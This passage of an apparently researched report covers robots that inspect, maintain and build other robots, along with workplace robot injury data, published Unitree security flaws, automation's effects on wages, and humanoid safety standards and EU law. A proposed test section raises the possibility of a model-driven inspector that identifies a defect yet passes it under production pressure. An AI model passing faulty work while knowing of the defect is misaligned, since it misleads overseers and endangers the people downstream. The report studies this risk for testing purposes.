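None of these tests scores the safety of several robots working together, and none involves making or repairing a robot. Among the closest examples, Google has shown a humanoid and a two-armed robot cooperating, but only as a demonstration. *HomeLoop* mentions the IndoorR2X benchmark, in which a language model plans chores for several robots, but it tests team planning rather than safety. EconoTimes reports that Google's robot models had a 96% success rate in a pick-and-pack trial at the carmaker Mercedes-Benz, but that rate measures whether the robot did the job, not whether it noticed danger. The humanoid with the light curtain works alone beside a conveyor belt.

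Eide and Holt propose industrial tests that would include inspecting quality, reporting anomalies and keeping to safety zones among several machines. The tests would be valuable, but so far they are only a draft from Wybe Labs, a company that wants its framework to become a basis for certification.

A useful first test would check whether a robot reports defects in another robot's work. Researchers could have one robot assemble shoulder joints, then secretly loosen a screw or leave out a washer in some of them. A second robot would inspect every joint. The researchers would record how many defects it found, how many good joints it rejected, and whether its reports led anyone to hold back the faulty joints. A human inspector and an ordinary camera system would provide baselines.

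The results of Chang and colleagues suggest comparing the inspector's stated judgments with its actions. A model might correctly identify a loose screw in a photograph, yet pass the same joint while working through a queue. The test should also vary the pressure on the robot to pass work, for example by telling it that production is behind schedule.

An inspector that runs the same model as the assembler would be especially important to test, because the two may share blind spots. Suppose a batch contains 20 defective joints, and the inspector catches 90% of the defects it can recognise. If it can recognise them all, it misses two on average. But if half the defects come from a mistake that both robots make, such as treating a half-inserted connector as fully inserted, the inspector misses all ten of those and, on average, one of the others, so eleven defective joints get through.

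Such a test would need many planted defects. If an inspector caught all 300 planted defects of one kind, researchers could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of defects of that kind. If defects occurred naturally in 20 of every 1,000 joints, it would take 15,000 joints to get 300 without planting them.

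## Accidents and security flaws

Most recorded robot-related deaths and injuries involved conventional factory robots rather than AI-controlled ones. These accidents are still relevant to robots that maintain other robots, because people have often died while repairing or cleaning a robot.

### Deaths and severe injuries

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 robot-related deaths in a national census of fatal injuries at work. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read each match to check that a robot was involved.

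Of the 41 deaths, 34 involved stationary robots and 32 happened in manufacturing. In 32 of the 41 cases, the robot hit the victim while moving under its own power. At least 24 descriptions (59%) mention maintenance. Of the 17 people whose type of maintenance was given, 12 died during small jobs (clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault). In a case that Layne cites from a separate investigation, a driverless forklift started up again and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. Nobody had properly shut it down and locked the power off.

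The share of descriptions that mention maintenance rose from 42% in 1992–2004 to 73% in 2005–2017. This may only reflect more detailed descriptions, since the share that name the robot type also rose, from 53% to 91%.

If people spent most of their time near robots on maintenance, it could cause most of the deaths without being especially dangerous. The census doesn't record those hours. If maintenance took up 5% of the time, it would be about 27 times as deadly per hour as other work near robots ((0.585 / 0.05) ÷ (0.415 / 0.95)). At 30%, it would be about three times as deadly. The likely reason for a higher risk is that workers may be standing within the robot's reach during programming, maintenance and setup, according to ISHN's *Friskier robots can be riskier robots*, which cites the US workplace-safety regulator, OSHA.

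The number of deaths hardly changed over the 26 years, at seven to nine in each period of five or six years, while the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If American factories followed the same trend, deaths per robot probably fell. But Layne thinks the search missed some deaths, and EHS Today reported an earlier NIOSH count of at least 61 between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more in a shorter period. The total therefore depends heavily on how researchers define and search for robot deaths.

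*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in the severe-injury reports that US employers sent to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54, mostly cutting off fingers or breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking bones in the legs and feet. The study recommends guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or foot.

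South Korea recorded 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*. That is about 34 a year, compared with about 10 in the American reports. These figures can't show which country's factories are more dangerous, because the American reports include only severe injuries and the two countries use different numbers of robots. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* notes that the frequency of robot injuries is hard to establish because there are no standard codes for them.

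### Injuries in Amazon's warehouses

Counts of deaths and amputations leave out sprains and strains, which are much more common. Amazon's warehouses provide better evidence about these injuries because the company runs sites with and without robots. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared injury records from 141 of the warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Sites with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries, those that made employees miss work. But they had 77% more non-severe injuries, after which employees stayed at work, often on lighter duties.

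Both changes make sense, because the robots do much of the heavy lifting and walking while people repeat the same few movements more quickly. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) also describes the team's analysis of thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those at robotic sites called the work less exhausting, but some had to pick items two to three times as fast as workers elsewhere.

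The total number of injuries would fall only if severe injuries had made up more than about 66% of the original number (0.77 / 1.17). For example, a warehouse with 50 severe and 50 non-severe injuries a year would go to 30 severe and about 89 non-severe, for a total of 119. Injuries per package could fall even if injuries per worker rose, because each worker handles more packages.

Amazon didn't choose at random which warehouses would get robots, so the robotic sites may be newer, handle different goods or employ less experienced people, any of which could affect injuries. The study partly addresses this problem by comparing sprains and strains with other injuries, at both types of site, during busy periods such as Prime Day and at other times. Sprains and strains rose more at the robotic sites when work was busiest. A permanent difference between the sites, such as building age, can't easily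 explain a gap that widens in busy periods.

Another possible explanation is that managers at robotic sites find light work for injured people who would otherwise stay at home. Their injuries would then count as non-severe, although nobody would be safer. But this would leave the total number of injuries unchanged, so it could explain the whole result only if severe injuries had initially made up about 66% of the total. Faster work is probably at least part of the cause.

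Simpler comparisons have given conflicting results. A report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of trade unions, found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, over 54% more than at its other sites, according to OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers*. Amazon's own figures for 2022, in Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren’t so sure* (2023), show 15% fewer recordable injuries at robotic sites and 18% fewer injuries that led to time off.

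Different definitions of a serious injury may explain part of the disagreement. A document published by the Senate HELP Committee counts an injury as serious if the worker misses work or moves to modified duties. If the unions used the same definition, their "serious" injuries include many that Burtch and colleagues would call non-severe. Both the unions and Amazon have a stake in the answer. Neither comparison adjusts for other differences between the sites.

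### Lawsuits against Tesla, FANUC and Figure

In 2025 robotics technician Peter Hinterdobler sued Tesla and FANUC over an accident at Tesla's Fremont plant. According to Manufacturing Dive's summary of his complaint, he was helping a Tesla engineer take apart a FANUC robot when its arm struck him "suddenly and without warning", with the force of a counterbalance weight of about 8,000 pounds (3,600 kg). He says the blow knocked him unconscious, and he is seeking $51 million, according to The Independent's *Tesla factory technician sues for $51 million*. Neither company responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

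According to Carscoops' *Worker Says Tesla Robot Knocked Him Out*, the suit also claims that the robot was in an area not meant for such equipment and that Tesla introduced new safety procedures for it after the accident. These are one side's allegations rather than a court's findings. Even if Tesla changed its procedures, that wouldn't prove the old ones were negligent.

If the counterbalance did drive the arm, switching off the electricity might not have prevented the accident, because a counterbalance can store energy even when the power is off. A robot that took other robots apart would face the same hazard. It might survive a blow that would kill a person, but it would still need to release the stored energy safely before removing the arm.

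Two older cases have somewhat firmer evidence. A FANUC robot killed a maintenance engineer at a Michigan car-parts factory in 2015, according to The Independent. Tesla reported to a Texas county that a robot had given a worker a "laceration, cut or open wound", according to Fortune (2023). Tesla's report is evidence of an injury, but the more dramatic details, including that the robot held the worker until a colleague pressed the emergency stop, come from the news site The Information.

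Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure, sued the company on 21 November 2025, according to Ngo (2025) in *Engineer says he was fired*. The case concerns an alleged danger rather than an injury. Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that Figure fired him days after his most direct complaints. According to Futurism, the suit describes a malfunctioning robot that narrowly missed an employee and punched a refrigerator's steel door, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep. Particle's *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing* reports that Gruendel also claims Figure weakened a safety plan it had shown to prospective investors. Figure has denied the allegations and said it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance.

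Industrial arms are normally strong enough to break a skull, so factories fence them off. That strength is more worrying in a humanoid meant to tidy bedrooms. Its safety depends on whether its controller reliably keeps the force below a safe limit when people are nearby. Independent force tests could settle this better than the lawsuit, because a court could decide why Figure fired Gruendel without deciding how dangerous its robots are.

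### Injuries from humanoids

Well-documented injuries from humanoids are hard to find, but this is weak evidence that humanoids are safe, because most have had little opportunity to hurt anyone. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports that shipments quadrupled in 2026 but that most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms.

Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, took a broader approach and collected 126 hazardous events involving humanoids. Half came from online videos, and the rest from research papers and reports of industrial demonstrations. The most common types were:

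- falling onto a person (18 events)
- hitting someone with an arm or the torso (15)
- moving wrongly because of a perception error (13)
- crushing or pinching someone while handing over an object (12).

In about 73% of the events, two or more warning signs overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Before a fall, for example, a foot might slip and the torso suddenly twist. Someone supervising dozens of robots would almost never notice and react in time, so the robot has to detect the problem itself and recover without cutting its power.

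Wen's collection is useful for deciding what to test, but it can't show how often humanoids hurt people. Its 18 falls may not all have injured someone. People are more likely to post a video of a spectacular fall than of an uneventful shift, and nobody knows how many hours humanoids have worked without incident.

Calculating an accident rate requires a complete count of injuries and the number of hours people spent near the robots. Suppose 1,000 humanoids each worked near people for 500 hours and injured nobody. The true rate could still be as high as about six injuries per million hours, at 95% confidence (3 / 500,000). At that rate, someone who worked beside a humanoid for 2,000 hours a year would have a 1.2% chance of injury each year. It would take ten times as many injury-free hours to lower this upper limit to 0.12%.

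More people may soon work close to humanoid robots. In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid designed for this, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). That is about a year sooner than the Agility commenter on Brooks's essay had expected. Only the robot's use in real workplaces can show how often it injures people.

### Security flaws in Unitree's robots

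An intruder who takes over a robot may be able to switch off the software that protects people. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that could give an attacker complete control of several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the G1 and H1 humanoids and the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots as affected. The researchers reported that a compromised robot could automatically take over others within wireless range. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), one flaw could affect both humanoids and four-legged robots because their built-in software comes from the same original code.

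The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. In July the company indicated that a fix might take years, according to a timeline in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a notice from AHA!, a group of security researchers. Unitree then stopped replying, and the researchers published the flaw on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. But AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates had not fixed the flaw it tracked, and *PT-2025-39519* (2025), an entry in the database of Positive Technologies, a security firm, lists no fixed version.

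The danger of rapid spread is real but easy to overstate. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot, and TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* notes that actual spread would depend on how owners set up and update their machines. As in an epidemic, spread depends heavily on how many others each compromised robot infects. If each one meets ten others before anyone notices, and half are vulnerable, it infects five. If owners have protected 95% of the robots, it infects 0.5 on average, and the outbreak dies out. Robots in separate homes rarely meet, but a factory may have dozens within range of each other.

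In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more flaws in the G1 and showed that one compromised G1 could attack another. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that Laflamme tested the attack on only two robots in the same room. Laflamme warned that an intruder could disable collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). Force and speed limits therefore protect people only if an intruder who controls the rest of the robot can't change them.

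Unitree responded much better this time, fixing a weakness in its online service within about two months and paying Laflamme $5,000. The problems inside the robot were harder to fix, and The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that no one had verified a corrected version of the robot's software by late August.

Updates can also carry risks. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a February notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reported that the update files for all of Unitree's current robots were poorly protected, so an unauthorised person could alter them. At the time, there was no publicly known way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge. Still, a company that relies on updates to fix its robots must deliver them securely.

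### When robots do the maintenance

Robots that maintain other robots could prevent many deaths, since at least 24 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study involved maintenance. Even robots that could only clear jams and clean sensors would be useful, because some of the people died doing these tasks, which are simpler than replacing gearboxes. Fewer stoppages would also help. When a robot retries a failed task and succeeds, as in FANUC's machining factory, people have one less reason to enter the work area.

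People would still have to do the jobs that maintenance robots couldn't. Suppose the robots took over 90% of the jobs for which people now enter a work area, and the remaining 10% were twice as dangerous as the average job had been. Deaths and injuries from maintenance would fall by 80% per working robot, but if the number of robots then grew tenfold, the total would double. Amazon's experience suggests that if technicians had to hurry from one difficult repair to the next, they might suffer more strains even as deaths fell. They would also have to make sure that both the broken robot and the one servicing it had stopped.

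A maintenance robot could spread faults as well as repair them. If a wrong setting made it overtighten screws, it could damage every machine it serviced before anyone noticed. It would also be an especially useful target for an intruder, because its work might require permission to open other robots, switch them off or change their software. Unlike most factory robots, it would travel around the plant and come within wireless range of many others.

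Faults in shared parts or software are harder to cope with than separate breakdowns, even if the average number of stopped robots is the same. If each of 1,000 robots independently has a 1% chance of being out of action on any day, about ten will need attention on a typical day, and almost never more than 25 will. If they share a fault that has a 1% chance each day of stopping them all, all 1,000 will stop together about once every 100 days. If the maintenance robots use the same parts or software, they will stop too, and people will have to repair them all.

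## Effects on jobs, wages and ownership

Robots that cleared jams and repaired other robots would make factories safer, but factories would employ fewer technicians. Humanoids are still too rare to affect employment statistics, so the best evidence about jobs comes from conventional industrial robots.

### How industrial robots have affected jobs

The usual starting point is *Robots and Jobs* (2020), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared 722 local labour markets in the United States. They had no count of the robots in each place, so they estimated exposure from the local mix of industries. For example, suppose a fifth of a town's workers make cars. If carmakers nationwide add 100 robots per 1,000 workers and no other industry adds any, the town's estimated increase is 20 robots per 1,000 workers.

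One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?* equates this to 3.3 jobs lost per robot nationwide between 1990 and 2007, and 6.6 per robot in the areas that received them. The national figure is lower because cheaper goods benefit people elsewhere. Comparing areas can't measure those benefits directly, so the national figure depends more on the economists' assumptions.

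Buying robots can both eliminate and create jobs. Suppose 100 people make 1,000 pumps a year, and robots take over 40% of the work. The factory then needs 60 people to make the same number of pumps, and would have to sell 67% more to employ 100 again. A modest price cut is unlikely to raise sales that much. But customers who pay less for pumps can spend more on other things, and the factory may buy more software or security services, which can create jobs in other industries.

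In Germany, job gains in other industries seem to have made up for the manufacturing jobs lost to robots. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the American method to 402 local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. For each robot, manufacturing lost about 1.7 jobs and other industries gained about 2.0, mostly in business services. Both estimates are imprecise, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero under the more cautious of the paper's two methods. The new jobs appeared mainly where car factories had added robots. Germany exports many cars, so a country that sells less abroad might not see the same gain.

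The overall effect in Germany was small, but some people were worse off. Workers already in manufacturing became more likely to stay at their plants, often in better-paid jobs, but factories hired fewer young people. Workers who had to leave their plant or industry lost earnings.

Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, followed the same people in China from 2010 to 2016 as robots spread through their cities' industries. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to robots, roughly the typical gap between a city and the average, lowered people's chance of having a job by 5 percentage points and their hourly pay by 8%. Those who kept working put in 8% more hours, so their annual earnings did not change significantly. The losses fell mainly on less educated workers, and many older people retired early.

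Other studies have found different effects. *Does robotization affect job quality?* (2022) cites research on six EU countries that found fewer jobs but no fall in wages. Giuntella and colleagues summarise a study which found that Spanish manufacturers that bought robots created jobs, but these firms may have taken customers from competitors that then cut staff.

The effects of robots on employment and wages are small when averaged over many studies. Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2025), in *Robots vs. Workers*, combined 644 estimates from 33 studies and found almost no overall effect on employment, though the results were worse for the United States, manufacturing and middle-skilled jobs. *Robots and wages* (2025), which covers 55 papers, puts the average effect on wages close to zero. It also finds signs that researchers who study the United States favour negative results, so US studies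 may overstate the losses. Schneider (2025), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, found at best a small productivity gain across 85 studies, which would leave little extra income to create new jobs.

These averages can't be extrapolated to a world full of robots. American companies added only about one robot per 1,000 workers between 1993 and 2007. At 3.3 jobs lost per robot, adding one robot per worker would eliminate 3.3 jobs for every worker, which is impossible. Also, most of the robots in these studies did a few fixed tasks such as welding, whereas makers of humanoid robots hope to automate almost any manual job.

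### Digit at Schaeffler

The German car-parts maker Schaeffler uses a humanoid robot called Digit at a factory in South Carolina. According to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, Digit carries 25-pound (11 kg) baskets of parts from a stamping press to a conveyor belt, taking about a minute per trip. It works two four-hour shifts a day, with a break to recharge. A person used to do this work, and Schaeffler promoted that worker to a supervisory position.

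Schaeffler plans to use hundreds of humanoid robots in the United States and Europe by 2030. The company could hardly promote a worker for each robot without losing most of the savings from using them. It may instead hire fewer new workers, as German factories did when they adopted robots. The people who missed out would be hard to count because they would never have held the jobs.

Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, puts the robot's cost at $10 to $25 an hour, compared with $20 for an entry-level job at Schaeffler's factory. Agility has also quoted a "fully loaded" price of $30 an hour, according to the trade-press item *Agility Robotics*. According to Wilkins in *Call The Sitter*, it is unclear whether any of these figures includes the pay of the Agility contractor who watches Digit at work. If Schaeffler had to pay for one such person per robot, Digit would probably save it nothing.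 Schaeffler also owns a minority stake in Agility, so its orders are weaker evidence that the robots pay for themselves than orders from an outside customer would be.

A McKinsey consultant estimated that about 200 humanoids were working in factories at the time of the Schaeffler report. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids, told the US Senate that it had more than 300 staff. The consultant expected 5 million humanoids in factories by 2040, without a large cut in manufacturing jobs. That is plausible even if each humanoid replaces one person, because hundreds of millions of people work in manufacturing worldwide.

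### The cost of one humanoid

Agility hasn't disclosed Digit's purchase price, so this comparison assumes a humanoid that costs $100,000, lasts five years and needs $10,000 a year for maintenance and electricity. Ignoring interest, that comes to $30,000 a year, or $15 an hour if the robot works one shift (2,000 hours a year). If it works at half human speed, it needs two hours to do what a person does in one, so the same work costs $30.

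The table shows the cost of doing one hour's worth of human work, with supervisors who earn $20 an hour.

| | Human speed | Half human speed |
|---|---|---|
| One shift, no supervisor | $15 | $30 |
| One shift, one supervisor per ten robots | $17 | $34 |
| One shift, one supervisor per robot | $35 | $70 |
| Three shifts (6,000 hours a year), no supervisor | $5 | $10 |
| Three shifts, one supervisor per ten robots | $7 | $14 |

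On one shift without a supervisor, the robot must reach 75% of human speed to match a $20 wage. UBTECH's 30 to 50% would not be enough. (Employers also pay payroll taxes and insurance for their workers, which would lower the threshold somewhat.)

A robot's durability matters about as much as its speed. Even a slow robot costs less than a person if it works three shifts, but only if it lasts for 30,000 hours. If it wore out after 10,000 hours, running it for three shifts without a supervisor would cost about $12 for the equivalent of an hour of human work at full speed, and $23 at half speed.

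### Wages when robots make robots

Part of a robot's price pays for human work, from mining to final assembly. Suppose a $100,000 robot takes 2,000 hours of this work at $30 an hour, or $60,000, and materials, energy and capital cost the other $40,000. If robots that last 10,000 hours did all the work at human speed, making each new robot would use up a fifth of another robot's life. The price would settle at $50,000, including $10,000 (a fifth of the price) for robot labour. At half human speed, the work would take 4,000 hours and the price would settle at about $67,000.

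Cheaper robots would lower the most that an employer would pay a person for the same work:

w ≤ c / s

If a robot can do a job as well as a person, the upper limit on the hourly wage for that job is c/s, where c is the hourly cost of using the robot and s is its speed relative to a person. At c = $15 and s = 0.5, the limit is $30, so a worker paid $20 an hour still costs less than the robot for the same work. If the robot's price and upkeep both halved and it reached human speed, the limit would fall to $7.50.

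The cost c is much more than the price of electricity. If a robot could earn its owner $50 an hour elsewhere, nobody could hire it for $7.50. The limit would therefore fall only as robots became plentiful.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) makes a similar argument for an economy where AI can do every kind of work. He measures a worker's skill by the computing power needed to replace it, including energy when the work is physical. A worker then can't earn more than that computing power is worth. As computing power grows, total output keeps growing, but wages level off. For example, if output rises from 100 to 1,000 while total wages rise from 60 to 90, workers earn 50% more, but their share of income falls from 60% to 9%.

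*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) is more pessimistic about wages. In its model, automation lowers wages by leaving people with fewer tasks, while new capital, such as robots and factories, raises them by making work on the remaining tasks more valuable. In one example, with ten units of capital per unit of labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time machines can do 91%. If full automation takes 20 years, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year, but wages collapse before automation is complete.

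Restrepo, by contrast, concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But in his model the economy before AI uses only human labour. Real workers also use factories, land and energy that other people own, and would have to compete with robot owners for them. When wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, they fall to what people would earn without machines, so the two results are compatible.

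How low wages would be under full automation remains uncertain. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, objects that the answer depends on which features of the economy Korinek and Suh hold fixed as machines become perfect substitutes for people. He reports that Korinek agrees their choice has no particular justification.

Wages could still rise under several conditions:

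- **Some essential tasks stay human.** With Korinek and Suh's figures, wages keep rising if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than about 18% a year and never reaches zero.
- **Customers or governments insist on people.** Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing.
- **Machines still make people more productive.** Trammell finds that wages then rise if doubling both people and machines would double output. But they could fall if investors moved their money from tools that help people to robots that work alone.
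- **AI speeds up research.** Better technology could make human work more valuable along with everything else.

Robots that make robots would help workers under the first condition, because capital would build up faster. In the toy economy, for example, the people who could do the last five hours of human work on each machine might earn a great deal until robots learned the job. Scarce land or minerals would make such gains less likely to last. In Korinek and Suh's model, when a fixed resource receives a tenth of the economy's income, wages peak after about ten years, even though people always do some of the tasks.

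How quickly jobs and wages change also depends on what limits the use of robots. If reducers or chips were scarce, employers would replace people gradually, and workers would have some time to change jobs. If robots were already plentiful and a software update enabled them to do a new trade, pay in that trade could drop suddenly. Restrepo describes the same contrast between scarce computing power and sudden advances in AI.

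### Who would receive the income

If labour's share of income falls, a larger share goes to the owners of robots, computing power and scarce resources. The main proposals for sharing that income are taxes, public ownership stakes and wider private ownership.

**A tax on robots** could protect jobs or raise money, but a tax high enough to stop companies from buying robots would raise very little. To make the robots in the example as expensive as a $20 worker, the tax would have to add $50,000 to the price of the one-shift robot and $450,000 to the price of the three-shift robot. Companies could also switch to machines that the tax didn't cover. The robot statistics that Dauth and colleagues used leave out conveyor belts and other single-purpose machines, and a tax law would need a similar boundary. Korinek and Suh find that slower automation could bring workers large gains but would sacrifice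 a growing share of output.

**A tax on all income from capital** avoids the need to define a robot. The usual objection is that it discourages investment. In Korinek and Suh's model, lower investment would hurt workers as well as owners as long as some essential tasks still needed people, because new capital raises wages. After full automation, extra capital no longer affects wages, so the objection is much weaker, although owners might still move their factories abroad. Trammell adds that governments could then redistribute more freely, since they would worry less about discouraging work.

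**Public stakes** would give everyone a claim on the profits. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. A government could do something similar with robots by holding shares in the companies that own them. In the earlier example, where output reached 1,000 and wages 90, a fund that owned a tenth of all capital would receive 91, slightly more than total wages. But if output rose only from 100 to 120 and wages fell from 60 to 40, the fund would receive 8, less than half of what workers had lost. A small stake would therefore be enough only if robots made the economy much larger. A government that relied on robot profits might also hesitate to stop dangerous robots.

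**Wider private ownership**, through employee shares or personal investment accounts, would avoid making the state a large shareholder. But shares in their own employer protect workers poorly, because a company that loses out to robots may cut jobs just as its share price collapses. Accounts holding shares in many companies would spread the risk, but somebody would have to pay into them for people without savings. Trammell expects most people to live eventually on redistribution or on returns from investments, even if those investments start small.

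Restrepo also mentions a universal income, which any of these taxes or a public fund could pay for. He points out that work has given people the sense that others would miss their contribution, which a payment could not replace.

The political problems may be harder to solve than the economic ones. One reader of Trammell's post worried that a few owners of capital could gain enough political power to weaken the welfare state. National schemes would also leave out people in countries that own few robots. Giuntella and colleagues warn that automation may make it harder for developing countries to grow by using their cheap labour. Workers there could lose their jobs to robots abroad and have no claim on the income from those robots.

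## Safety standards and law

A robot's owner may have to pay if the robot injures somebody. Laws determine who pays and what a manufacturer must do before selling a robot. Committees of engineers write technical standards that fill in the details. These standards are usually voluntary, but following them is often the easiest way to show that a machine is legal.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

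Cutting the power usually makes a robot arm on a fixed base safe, but it makes a humanoid fall, because a humanoid needs its motors to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* notes that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM calls stability the number one safety concern with humanoids.

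Engineers distinguish three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts power. Category 2 stops the movement but leaves the power on. An emergency stop normally has to be category 0 or 1, which makes category 1 the obvious choice for a humanoid.

An early safety controller for Agility Robotics' humanoid robot Digit sat outside the robot, so Digit fell over if communication failed, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility then put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop. This stop keeps the motors powered until Digit has come to a gentle halt, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. An Agility manager told MIT Technology Review that a humanoid might use that time to put down its load and get onto all fours.

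A controlled stop works only if the motors, battery and balance software are still working. It also takes longer, so the robot needs more clear space around it. A person walking towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres if an arm takes half a second to detect them and stop. If a humanoid needs 2.5 seconds to detect the person, put down its load and kneel, the person covers 4 metres, which is more than the three metres Brooks advises people to keep from a walking humanoid.

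### ISO 10218 and the draft for balancing robots

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial arms, and its third edition was published in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). Part 1 covers the arm and Part 2 covers its installation. Part 1 treats the arm as an incomplete machine, because the danger depends on what somebody attaches to it. An arm that is fairly harmless with a soft gripper can be deadly with a blade. Similarly, the new edition doesn't use the term "collaborative robot", because only a particular use of a robot can count as collaborative.

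The standard has separate requirements for emergency stops, protective stops (which a sensor can trigger) and normal stops. It describes two main ways for an arm to work near people. The arm can slow down or stop as a person approaches, or it can limit its power and force so that a collision does little harm. The new edition also covers cybersecurity where it affects safety.

An arm on a moving base is only partly covered, since ISO excludes the hazards of mobility from Part 1. The British standards body BSI explains in a project proposal why the other standards don't fill this gap for balancing robots:

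| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial arms and their installation | Hazards of moving around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that have to balance |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Industrial workplaces |

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. The draft covers industrial robots, legged or wheeled, with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under a person's control. It would therefore not cover a fully teleoperated humanoid, even though such a robot could fall on someone just as easily. A second part will cover installation.

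In mid-2026 ISO listed the standard as a committee draft, which still has to go through at least one wider vote. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that a September guide reviewed five ISO texts for humanoids and legged robots and found that none had been published. The German standards body DIN lists a planned European version.

Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who chairs the ISO working group, told MIT Technology Review that he wants to standardise the goal rather than the method. One robot could kneel and another sit down, as long as both ended up safe. This is sensible while designs are changing quickly, but it makes the choice of test very important. Tech Briefs' *Safety in motion* names staff of Boston Dynamics and Agility among the leaders of the US delegation. These employees probably know more than anyone about how humanoids fall, but their employers benefit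 from a standard that their robots can meet.

Standards committees have had little help from research. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards or cybersecurity.

### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It defines a manufacturer as a person or company that makes machines and markets them under its own name, or that makes them for its own use. A company whose robots built more robots for its own factory would therefore have to comply even if it never sold one. (Machines specially designed for temporary use in research laboratories are exempt, which probably covers experiments such as Columbia's.)

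Before using or selling a robot, the manufacturer must assess its safety, prepare technical documentation and attach the CE mark, which declares that the robot meets EU rules. It must keep the documentation for at least ten years. Authorities can demand the source code if they need it to check safety. The manufacturer must also ensure that later units of the same model still meet the rules when the production process changes. If robots on the production line changed how they assembled a joint, the manufacturer would have to consider whether the joint was still safe.

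Most manufacturers can do the safety assessment themselves, with exceptions listed in Annex I of the regulation. For machinery in Part A of that annex, an outside body must examine the design, the individual machine or the manufacturer's quality system. Part A includes safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An example would be a neural network that stops the robot when a person comes too close and keeps learning from the factory's cameras. It is less clear whether the same network would count if it stopped learning before the robot was sold.

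The outside assessment covers only the learned safety function. A robot might choose its actions with a vision-language-action model while a conventional controller limits its force and speed. If only the controller performs a safety function, nobody outside the company has to examine the model. But in tests by Chang and colleagues, models caused harm with gentle movements that a force limit would not prevent.

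Annex III also sets specific requirements for self-learning control systems. These systems must not make a machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The first requirement suits a robot arm in a work cell better than a humanoid advertised for any manual job.

The European Commission can add a type of machinery to Part A if it poses a serious risk and there are no suitable European standards, or if existing methods can't assess the risk with confidence. Balancing humanoids might qualify on both grounds. The Commission's decision is based partly on accident data, which member states have to provide only every five years. The first deadline was in July 2025 and the next is in July 2030. On Epoch's estimates, the world could be making well over a million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The Commission can use other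 information sooner, but would have to look for it.

A **substantial modification** makes whoever carries it out the legal manufacturer of the modified machine. The change can be physical or digital, and it must meet all of these conditions:

1. It happens after the machine has been sold or put to use.
2. The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
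4. It makes extra protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

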